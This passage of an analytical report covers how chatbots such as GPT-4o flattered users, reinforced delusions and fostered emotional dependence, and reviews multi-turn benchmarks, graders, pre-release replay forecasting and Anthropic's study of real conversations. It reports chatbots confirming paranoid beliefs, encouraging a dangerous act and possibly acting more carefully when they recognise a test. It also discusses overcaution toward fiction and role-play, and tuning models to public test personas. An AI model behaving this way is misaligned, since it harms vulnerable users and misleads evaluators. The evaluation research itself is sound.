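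Willison (2025), a programmer, had called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. The second account's technical detail deserves that praise, but OpenAI wrote mainly about the process and did not say who approved the release or how much the prospect of growth influenced them.

Growth mattered to OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the New York Times that tracking how often people used the product had been controversial inside the company in early 2023. By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure. Schechner and colleagues quote someone who worked on GPT-4o as saying that training on user preferences had produced a "wow" bump in daily users. Engineers kept relying on these preferences for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make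 the model unsafe.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how its technology responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff were then arguing over Replika, a companion app that used the technology. Krueger considered this risky, while others thought adults should be free to use such an app. She told the New York Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's system card had also described the risk of emotional reliance the previous summer, but according to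 OpenAI, its research on that risk was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the New York Times that the company wants to help users "thrive and reach their goals", and that it looks at whether they return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. This is reasonable to measure, since people do go back to useful tools, but they also go back to a chatbot that flatters them. OpenAI can't tell from the return rate alone which of these reasons brings users back.

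This evidence doesn't prove that OpenAI released HH to meet a growth target. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a target of a 5% rise in daily users by the end of the year, but it dates from October 2025, six months after the release. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources for safety testing by April 2025, but offers no evidence that haste affected this update. OpenAI's experts had time to find the problem, and the company released the update anyway. Many of the reporters' sources were anonymous, although OpenAI's own account confirms the central point, that favourable user data outweighed the testers' doubts.

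The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Testers may often feel that a new version is slightly off because they are used to the old one. If nine in ten such warnings were false alarms, a company that heeded them all would rarely release anything. OpenAI has not published how often its testers objected to updates that turned out to be harmless. But it could have taken the warning seriously without cancelling the update, by waiting a few days and asking HH a hundred questions designed to invite flattery.

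The return to GG is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew by then that sycophancy was a problem and Altman had blamed more than one update. OpenAI judged that the gains in mathematics, science and coding were worth keeping. It may have thought GG's milder flattery was only annoying, even though its leaders had already received the March emails.

That spring, OpenAI declared a "code orange", an internal emergency, over sycophancy and put more people and money into the problem. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also says it adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify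 them. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and, according to Digital Trends, claimed it was more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor. If that is accurate, OpenAI was able to reduce sycophancy considerably within months of deciding to, which supports the view that the earlier problem was largely one of priorities.

Priorities don't explain everything. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and praised its specific advice. She said its one weakness was that it could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. Wong replied that OpenAI had made "meaningful improvements" to its safeguards in long conversations. If Vasan is right, OpenAI had improved individual replies but still had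 trouble with patterns across a conversation, as one would expect from a company that now cared about the problem but still worked mostly from short tests.

OpenAI's decisions explain the release of HH better than the limits of testing do, although those limits could still lead a more careful company to miss a delusion that takes three weeks to develop. OpenAI also chose which tests to run. It had already helped run the month-long trial of ChatGPT, so it had the means to study long use before it released HH.

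The pressure to please users remains. Schechner and colleagues report that when Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google in December 2025, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company carefully balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing.

Internal records could show how OpenAI struck that balance in April 2025. Georgetown Law's list of open questions includes who authorised the update, how it scored on the company's safety measures, and what score would have stopped it. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that the states, which sued in October 2026, allege that OpenAI weakened safeguards to put revenue first and misled users about its safety testing. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into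 ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general had already subpoenaed OpenAI in June for its records on sycophancy and user retention.

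## Can longer tests find these failures before release?

Longer tests find failures that a single message can't show. Since August 2025, researchers have had chatbots talk to simulated users for 12 to 30 turns, and some models began to endorse delusions well before the last turn. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own multi-turn tests. But none of these tests is nearly as long as the roughly 300 hours Allan Brooks spent talking to ChatGPT, so a chatbot could pass them all and still fail with someone who talks to it for that long.

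### Recordings, simulations and real people

In a replay test such as DelusionEval, a new model passes if it tells the man who keeps seeing the number 417 that the sightings are probably chance. But his next recorded message was a reply to the old chatbot, which had called the pattern "striking", so the test can't show whether the better answer would have calmed him or started an argument.

A simulated user can respond to the model's new answers, so those answers affect the rest of the conversation. This makes simulation the better design for finding spirals that the model's own replies help create. A trial with real people can also show how participants are doing a month later, such as whether they still talk to their families.

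Replay tests use the most realistic messages if the recordings come from real users. Moore and colleagues point out that none of the earlier delusion tests they reviewed used such recordings. But someone has to be harmed first and then hand over very private conversations. Replay is therefore better for checking whether a new model would repeat a known failure than for discovering a new one.

Trials are the slowest option. The experiments on emotional dependence took three or four weeks and needed about a thousand people or more, which is too much to repeat for each new version. A developer also can't ethically ask people who are becoming psychotic to use a chatbot it suspects of feeding delusions, and a trial in healthy people would need an enormous number of participants to detect a rare harm. Trials seem most useful for finding which chatbot behaviours hurt people. Developers can then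 use cheaper tests to check every update for those behaviours.

### Two tests that disagreed about Claude

Sam Paech, an independent researcher, released Spiral-Bench in August 2025. The test runs 30 conversations of 20 turns each, in which Kimi K2, an openly available Chinese model, plays a trusting "seeker" who likes big ideas. Some conversations begin with signs of mania, and others with a conspiracy theory or a question about AI consciousness. GPT-5 grades each of the tested chatbot's replies for nine behaviours, including pushback, referrals to help, sycophancy and reinforcement of delusions.

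In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis and colleagues reprint the instructions for Kimi K2, which plays the user. It is allowed to be led into delusional thinking but "should not be the primary instigator". This rule is clever because if the conversation still ends in a delusion, the tested model has probably done some of the leading. But it also makes the test less informative about users like Eugene Torres, who may bring up a strange idea themselves.

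The Decoder reports that GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored over 86 points and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. GPT-5's high score is somewhat suspect because GPT-5 was also the grader. Moore and colleagues report that every model Paech tested reinforced delusions.

Two weeks later, Tim Hua published a similar test, which he had built in ten days as a side project. In Hua's *AI-induced psychosis* (2025), Grok-4 played nine users whose mental state got worse over 12 messages. Three believed they had made a discovery in mathematics or science, three suspected that the world was a simulation, and three had other delusions. Hua used Grok-4 partly because Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o refused to play these users. Grok-4 also graded the replies. Testing eleven models cost about $100.

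DeepSeek-V3 did worst. On average it pushed back about as much as GPT-4o, but GPT-4o began to object towards the end, when the users' plans became dangerous. DeepSeek-V3 encouraged one user to go through with something that would probably have killed him. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed this difference. GPT-5 did clearly better than GPT-4o, and often sounded supportive while disagreeing.

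Claude Sonnet 4 did very well in Hua's test and very poorly in Spiral-Bench. To check whether the model playing the user explained the gap, Hua replaced Grok-4 with Kimi K2, but that made no apparent difference. He then pasted messages from both tests into Claude's website, where Claude went along with the ones from Spiral-Bench but not the ones from his test.

He guesses that Claude was more careful with his users because they were obviously in trouble. They had lost jobs or marriages and were drifting away from their families, whereas the Spiral-Bench seeker is mostly just excited. This was a quick check, not a proper experiment, but the explanation is plausible. It is also worrying, because Brooks was more like the seeker, and a developer who tested only with visibly distressed users could have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was safe.

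### A test of suicide risk

VERA-MH comes from Spring Health, a mental health company. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) limited the first phase to suicide risk and left subjects such as psychosis for later. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe the current version, which has 100 simulated users. Clinicians assigned high suicide risk to 30 of them, medium to 30, low to 30 and none to ten.

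Each simulated user in VERA-MH has two conversations of up to 30 turns. They can leave early if they stop getting anything useful, and many do, apparently out of frustration. If every model had the recommended 200 conversations, the published message counts work out to an average of only 10 to 13 chatbot replies per conversation. Real users leave too, so this is somewhat realistic, but it means VERA-MH provides little evidence about people who stay for hundreds of turns.

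A second model grades each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. They cover whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and was honest about the limits of AI. The questions on each subject start with the most serious faults, and the first fault the grader finds determines the rating, so developers can see which fault led to each rating. Testing one company's model costs about $220.

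Belli and colleagues ran the test on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They chose to report the ratings separately for each subject, so each model has 20 numbers and there is no overall winner. They acknowledge that this makes models harder to compare.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared the automatic grader with clinicians, using an earlier version of the test that had ten simulated users. Six clinicians rated 90 conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Their agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A GPT-4o grader agreed with their consensus at 0.81.

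These are good figures for such a difficult subject, and the detailed questions probably helped. But the grading models missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put in the most harmful category, depending on the model. The clinicians also disagreed with each other, most often because one saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm.

All the clinicians worked for Spring Health and used its rating guide. Their agreement shows that people can apply the guide consistently, but not that chatbots with good ratings prevent suicides.

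In half of the check's conversations, the GPT-4o grader also found that the chatbot (GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro) had failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

### Distress with and without a delusion

Aquilina and colleagues, in *Lost in Delusion*, used simulated users to separate the effects of delusion from those of distress. They had Claude Opus 4.6 invent 30 users by combining features from 40 public reports of delusions that chatbots had reinforced. Each user's 16-turn conversation with a chatbot has two versions. In one, the user becomes steadily more distressed and eventually mentions self-harm or harm to others. In the other, the user does the same but also has a delusion, such as believing that the chatbot is a god. Both versions begin with the same untroubled turns, so differences in the chatbot's later replies should come mainly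 from the delusion.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the user's delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. The smaller models also suggested getting help less often when the user was delusional. OLMo-3-7B, for example, suggested it at least once during the dangerous last four turns in 66% of conversations when the user was only distressed, but in 22% when the user was also delusional.

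When the researchers asked the models to assess the distress during those last turns, the models identified it in at least 88% of cases, whether or not a delusion was present, but then often failed to act on it.

Aquilina and colleagues suspect that a model builds up "narrative debt" each time it accepts part of a delusion, which makes later objections harder. In the delusional conversations, models that had accepted the user's premises for many turns in a row were less likely to suggest help (a correlation of −0.44). In the other conversations, such models were slightly more likely to suggest it (+0.26). These results fit the idea, but a model that is bad at handling delusions would both accept more and suggest help less often, so the correlation can't establish the cause.

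They also tried seven remedies on the four open models. In most of them, the model first wrote notes for itself, such as an assessment of the user's distress, an assessment of whether the user was delusional, or advice on how to reply. Only combining the delusion assessment with advice significantly reduced how often the models confirmed delusions. Even then, the models offered help to delusional users less often than to users without a delusion. A standing safety instruction may have reduced confirmation a little, but the result was too uncertain to tell.

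Assessing distress, the most obvious remedy, did little for users with delusions, where it mattered most. When the user was only distressed, it cut the odds of a reply that enabled harm by 64% (an odds ratio of 0.36). A delusion multiplied that ratio by 2.69, to about 0.97, so the odds fell by only about 3%.

Having the model summarise the conversation before it replied made it less likely to suggest help. It also seemed to make the model confirm delusions more often, perhaps because it had just restated them. OpenAI's safety summaries differ because a separate model writes them and they contain facts about danger, not the user's whole story, but it would still be worth checking whether they have the same effect.

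The successful remedy also has a weakness, because it relies on the model to detect delusions. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly classified 62% of the turns without delusions as delusional.

Simulated conversations are also an imperfect way to compare remedies, because they soon diverge from one another. Aquilina and colleagues suggest freezing a conversation partway through and generating the next reply under each remedy. This would keep the realism of a developing conversation and compare the remedies as fairly as replay does.

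### What the companies now test

In October 2025, OpenAI published results for an updated GPT-5 and announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. The first two columns of figures show how often an automatic grader found that replies complied with OpenAI's rules. The last column comes from clinicians, who compared the new model with GPT-4o.

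| Subject | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The old score for psychosis and mania is surprisingly low, given that OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement in mental health emergencies just that August. The company seems to have written a good test of how the model handled delusions only after releasing it.

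OpenAI selected the conversations in each test, more than 1,000 of them, because they were likely to produce bad replies, so these scores don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. The selection may also exaggerate the improvement. If OpenAI picked conversations in which the old model had failed, that choice would lower the old model's score, and some of the gain would appear even if the new model were no better. OpenAI doesn't explain which model's failures it used to select them.

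The clinicians also found a good improvement, but a smaller one. In the first row, the failure rate measured by the automatic grader fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction, while the clinicians found a 39% reduction. The two reductions have different baselines, so they don't contradict each other. Clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies.

OpenAI built a separate set of difficult cases for long conversations and estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". The accompanying chart is about users who ask for self-harm instructions, so the result may not apply to delusions or dependence. OpenAI doesn't say how long the conversations were, or whether the 95% refers to single replies or whole conversations. If it refers to single replies, and failures are independent, 95% reliability would mean a 64% chance of at least one failure in a conversation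 with 20 such replies. If it refers to whole conversations, fewer than 5% of them would contain a failure.

A high score means that the model follows OpenAI's rules. The company uses the same written guides to train its models and to grade them, so the score partly measures whether the training worked. Finding out whether users are better off would take a different kind of study. OpenAI says that before Adam Raine died, ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A grader who saw those replies one by one might have passed most of them.

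OpenAI has kept running multi-turn tests since then. In those it ran on GPT-6 Astra, the danger is typically not apparent from any single message, so these tests resemble the gradual failures of 2025 more closely than a set of alarming questions would.

Anthropic's combination of replay and simulated users makes sense because replay tests whether a model can change course after bad replies presented as its own, while simulation shows whether it would write such replies itself.

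Outsiders have tested Google's models in much the same way. In Hua's tests with simulated users, Gemini 2.5 Pro told the users they were not crazy in almost 20% of its replies, but it often objected once their plans became extreme.

### The model is not the product

Most of these tests reach the model through an API, which lets software send it messages, while ordinary users go through a website or an app. Kirgis and colleagues compared the two by having Kimi K2 hold 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and in ChatGPT, using 14 of the Spiral-Bench openings. ChatGPT offers no automatic way to exchange the messages, so research assistants copied them back and forth by hand.

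Two assistants marked each example of a behaviour in a reply and gave it a strength from 1 to 3. The figures are the average total per reply.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Delusion reinforcement | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All positive behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
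| Referrals to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much better in ChatGPT than through the API, and referred users to help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the pattern was, if anything, the reverse. Developers therefore can't assume that the product is consistently safer or less safe than the model and correct for the difference.

The evidence is stronger for GPT-4o, whose 5.3-point gap in negative behaviours is more than twice the uncertainty implied by the published standard errors. For GPT-5, the gap in negative behaviours is well within the range of chance, and the gap in positive behaviours is borderline. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) also points out that Kirgis and colleagues ran no significance test on sycophancy, and the small differences in that row could easily be chance.

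In ChatGPT, GPT-4o's referrals to help peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's kept rising until near the end. One assistant wrote that GPT-4o calmed the user for five turns, but "suddenly after around turn 7 it switched and started to escalate rapidly". That conversation would have passed a five-turn test. GPT-4o was safer in ChatGPT than through the API at the start of conversations, but after turn 15 it reinforced delusions about as strongly in both, so whatever had made the product safer had apparently stopped working.

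Kirgis and colleagues list several possible reasons for the differences between the API and ChatGPT: a different system prompt, extra filters, access to tools, or differences in how OpenAI trained or compressed the two versions. OpenAI also switches some sensitive conversations in ChatGPT to a different model, and nothing indicates that this happens through the API. Testing without such protections can make the product look worse than it is.

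Memory could have the opposite effect. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that memory contributes to delusions but could not test this, because they used temporary chats to keep the conversations separate. VERA-MH also treats every conversation as new, and leaves out pop-ups and any handover to human staff.

Updates can also make test results out of date. Through the same API address, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August 2025, but more positive than negative in October. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model in between, so the change may be the improvement it announced. The August result was also hard to reconcile with GPT-5's top score on Spiral-Bench that month. The most likely explanation is that the top score belonged to another version of GPT-5, since OpenAI offers developers one version for general use and another that is meant to match ChatGPT.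 A reader who saw only the name "GPT-5" could have drawn the wrong conclusion about ChatGPT.

Developers could avoid much of this by testing the finished product with simulated users, with its memory and filters switched on, and repeating the test after each update. Outsiders would need the companies' help to run such tests on a large scale.

### Invented users and automatic graders

Simulated users often don't write like real ones. A commenter on *AI-induced psychosis* objected that Hua's simulated users wrote several well-spelled sentences every time, while the most common message in the real transcripts he had seen was something like "yes" or "okay". Another reader replied that he normally wrote whole paragraphs to chatbots, so there may be no single realistic style. The objection still matters because a chatbot that gets only "okay" has to supply the next idea itself.

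In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians gave the simulated users an average of 2.9 out of 5 for realistic communication. The users' openness about suicidal thoughts matched the researchers' instructions in only 36.5% of ratings. This mismatch weakens a test meant to include people who barely hint at their plans. Real people might also seem unrealistic to a clinician, since few write to a chatbot as they would talk to a therapist.

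In the strangest example, from Kirgis and colleagues, a simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then said it was in the ambulance and later at the hospital, apparently all in one sitting. GPT-5 responded positively throughout.

Researchers have tried to make simulated users more natural. Spiral-Bench instructs Kimi K2, which plays the user, to write in lower-case letters and vary the length of its messages. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes simulated users that imitate the writing style and concerns of real people, based on their old Reddit posts. But even a simulated user that imitates someone's style perfectly might not change its mind, get tired or become attached as that person would.

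If the simulated users are unconvincing, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would with a customer. The commenter on Hua's post thought the models, too, could probably tell that the users were fake. That was a guess, and the studies described here did not measure the effect. A developer could look for it by comparing a model's replies in real and simulated conversations on the same subjects. If the model did much better with the simulated users, that would be a reason to investigate further.

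A model can also score well because its developer trained it on the test. VERA-MH creates new conversations each time, so memorising old ones doesn't help, but its 100 personas are public. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a company could tune a model to these personas, or run the test several times and publish the best result.

Graders can also be unreliable. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the two human graders agreed well on whether a reply referred the user to help (a kappa of 0.73), but hardly better than chance on whether it gave harmful advice (0.13). GPT-5 agreed with them only slightly better on harmful advice, at about 0.20. A low score for harmful advice is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot rarely gives it, whether people or GPT-5 graded the replies.

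Some graders also get too little of the conversation to catch failures that build up over many replies. The grader in *Lost in Delusion* judged each reply using at most three earlier turns. That is enough to catch a reply that confirms a delusion, but the grader would probably have passed the chatbot that told a man on sixty evenings that his business partner's emails were a little dismissive.

### Too much caution

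A model could do well on many of these tests by treating every user as if they needed psychiatric care. One commenter on *AI-induced psychosis* worried that chatbots would suspect psychosis too readily and refuse to engage with role-play, fiction or unusual but valuable ideas. Companies have a reason to prefer overcautious replies, which are unlikely to lead to lawsuits.

According to Kirgis and colleagues, Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He promised to relax the restrictions. Wrongly treating even 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users as delusional would affect 8 million people, many times the number who OpenAI estimates show signs of psychosis or mania.

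Bluntness can also be a mistake with people who really are ill, because they may feel dismissed and go to a chatbot that agrees with them. Kimi K2 rejected delusions more firmly than any other model in Hua's test, but the therapy manual he consulted recommends gentle questions over confrontation. In *Lost in Delusion*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as safe as GPT-5.5 but more dismissive of users' feelings, scoring 0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2. Graders agreed poorly about dismissiveness, so the difference is uncertain.

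Experts also disagree about how a chatbot should correct people. Another commenter on Hua's post argued that it should plainly tell people when it thinks they are wrong, and that training it to steer them gently would teach it to manipulate. Hua thought a small amount of training based on therapists' guidelines would do more good than harm.

Tests can at least measure unnecessary caution. VERA-MH includes its ten users without suicide risk for this purpose, and slightly lowers a chatbot's score for a false alarm. A delusion test could do the same with a novelist who wants help with the dates in a thriller about the number 417. A good model would help him, but would still detect the change if he stopped talking about the book and began asking who was sending him the number.

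## Can monitoring of real use find what tests miss?

Developers can look for failures in their records of real conversations as well as in conversations they invent. Anthropic searched 1.5 million of Claude's conversations for signs that the chatbot was distorting users' beliefs, and its rates imply about 1,100 severe cases. OpenAI now replays recent ChatGPT conversations through new models before releasing them. Both methods can find failures that testers didn't think of, but neither tracks a person across conversations. OpenAI's forecasts can also be wrong: one new model encouraged emotional dependence three times as often as the company had forecast.

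### The argument for learning from deployment

OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment" means releasing a model, studying how people use it and applying the lessons to the next one. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published by OpenAI, gives the basic reason: "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". OpenAI can't predict everything people will do with its technology, so it promises to release new systems gradually, to a steadily widening group.

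OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025, gives a more ambitious version of the argument. OpenAI used to expect AI to become powerful in one sudden jump, so it treated early systems with great caution and in 2019 initially withheld the language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. If that is right, OpenAI argues, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety", because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

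The delusion tests support part of this argument. Before 2025, few testers would have thought to write a conversation in which a man asks more than fifty times whether his equation is real. Once such conversations existed, Moore and colleagues could build a test from chat logs, and Aquilina and colleagues could base their simulated users on public reports. But outside researchers built both tests from the experiences of people who said chatbots had harmed them.

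### The cost to users

Critics objected to OpenAI's post as soon as it appeared. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry would be allowed to do it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that OpenAI's caution with GPT-2 was already a form of iterative deployment, because the company released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He feared that the post placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to delay a release and required them to have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent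 and the changes between them are small.

The updates to GPT-4o came close to Trager's favourable case, since there were several a year and OpenAI expected the one in April 2025 to be subtle. Real use exposed that update's blatant flattery within days but took much longer to expose delusions and dependence. This was probably because users complained about the flattery at once, while people in a delusion rarely complain about the chatbot.

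OpenAI was defending deployment as a source of safety lessons at about the time that Etienne Brisson was sending questionnaires to strangers on Reddit. Users were harmed in the process, and their relatives, along with reporters and lawyers, did much of the work of finding the lessons. OpenAI could have looked for itself, since that same month it published a study with MIT that had searched millions of conversations for signs of emotional use. A similar search for delusions might have found some of Brisson's cases before he did.

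The episode is a stronger argument against deploying a chatbot without monitoring it than against learning from deployment. Monitoring still can't answer Chaudhry's objection, because someone has to have the bad conversation before the developer can find it. It can only reduce how many people have the same kind of conversation afterwards.

### Anthropic's search through real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", their term for the potential of a conversation to lead the user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They also looked for circumstances that might make this more likely, such as attachment to the chatbot.

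A small Claude model first removed conversations that were unlikely to be relevant, such as requests for help with code. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure and described what had happened. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. This let the researchers learn, for example, that a group of users believed they were being stalked, without reading those users' messages.

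The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What Claude looked for | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted moral judgments | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
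| Attachment | The user no longer knows who they are without the chatbot | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | The user can't get through the day without it | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,500 |

The first row measures how often the chatbot itself replied badly, which OpenAI's estimates of users in distress left out. It isn't a count of delusions, because the severe category also includes invented information, and Anthropic would also class a chatbot's confirming someone's self-diagnosis without caveats as severe.

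The 19 chat logs came only from people who reported harm, but Sharma and colleagues drew their sample at random and still found the same kind of spiral. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". These conversations typically ran to 30 to 50 exchanges or more. In most conversations with distorted beliefs, the distortion grew over time, while distorted moral judgments and actions mostly stayed at the same level. A test of opening messages would therefore be more likely to underestimate distorted beliefs than distorted judgments or actions.

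Some users said they had acted on what Claude told them. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. In another 0.018%, users regretted something they had done with Claude's help, such as sending a message it had written. The true figures are probably higher, because users who act on a conversation may not come back to tell Claude what happened.

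### How accurate were the ratings?

The study reports that more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that called every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases. Rating a severe case as moderate also counts as agreement, although the study's main figures depend on that distinction.

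The first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations that people had rated moderate or severe on some measure. The rest never reached the main rating, which lowers the measured rates. False alarms raise them. For example, one measure was meant to find users who treat Claude as their master, but it also flagged users who made Claude call *them* "Master". Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

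They also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users had acted in ways they seemed to regret, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief and acted on it. A developer who read only the worst-rated conversations would therefore be more likely to find actions users regretted than false beliefs they had acted on.

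Training on human preferences may not correct disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to each one 32 times, and used a preference model, which scores replies during training, to pick the best ones. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as replies overall, so the preference model did little to encourage or discourage the behaviour.

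The rated conversations went back to late 2024. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the following year, most sharply around June 2025, just after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 4 may be part of the explanation, since it did very poorly in Spiral-Bench that summer. But the rise took several months, and the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed. A developer that ran this analysis every month could have started investigating in the summer of 2025, whatever the cause.

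The study treats each conversation separately, which is its biggest limitation for finding harms that develop slowly. If the man who writes "Rough day, can we talk?" every night opens a new chat each time, the classifier processes a series of kind, unremarkable conversations. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its safeguards, which work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying users instead of single conversations.

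### Replaying real conversations before release

Monitoring finds a failure after release. OpenAI has tried to find failures earlier by testing each new model on conversations that people had with the previous one. Its researchers described these "production evaluations" in a post in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues published a fuller study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in June 2026.

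The method is a replay test. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep everything that came before each one, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades that reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After the release, the researchers grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast from the replays. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

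Picking messages instead of conversations helps the test include many late replies, because a conversation with 200 turns gets 200 chances to be chosen. The test is also hard for the model to distinguish from real use. When asked to tell the two apart, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of traditional tests. The traditional tests mostly covered coding, mathematics and deception, so the result doesn't show how often a model would recognise simulated users in distress.

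According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were far larger. In 13 cases where the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

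The method did worse on the subjects that matter most here. The table gives the number of bad replies per 100,000.

| Kind of bad reply | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

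In all three rows, a forecaster who simply assumed that nothing would change from GPT-5.2 would have been closer, though only slightly in the last two. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was no better on average than that assumption. It did tend to win when a rate changed a lot, but emotional dependence was an exception. (The researchers also revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before they looked at the results.)

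The method may have missed dependence for several reasons. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real product, which they expect to fix. The method's design could also contribute because, like any replay test, it would miss warmth that builds up over twenty of GPT-5.4's own replies and draws warmer messages from the user. The researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments. That counts against this second explanation, though it might still hold for dependence.

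The users may have changed too. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, between collecting the GPT-5.2 conversations and measuring GPT-5.4 in March. Some people who were attached to GPT-4o may have moved to GPT-5.4. If they made up 0.1% of its traffic, and a fifth of the replies they got encouraged dependence, they would add 20 bad replies per 100,000, about the size of the error. This is only a guess, but OpenAI could check it by measuring again without former GPT-4o users.

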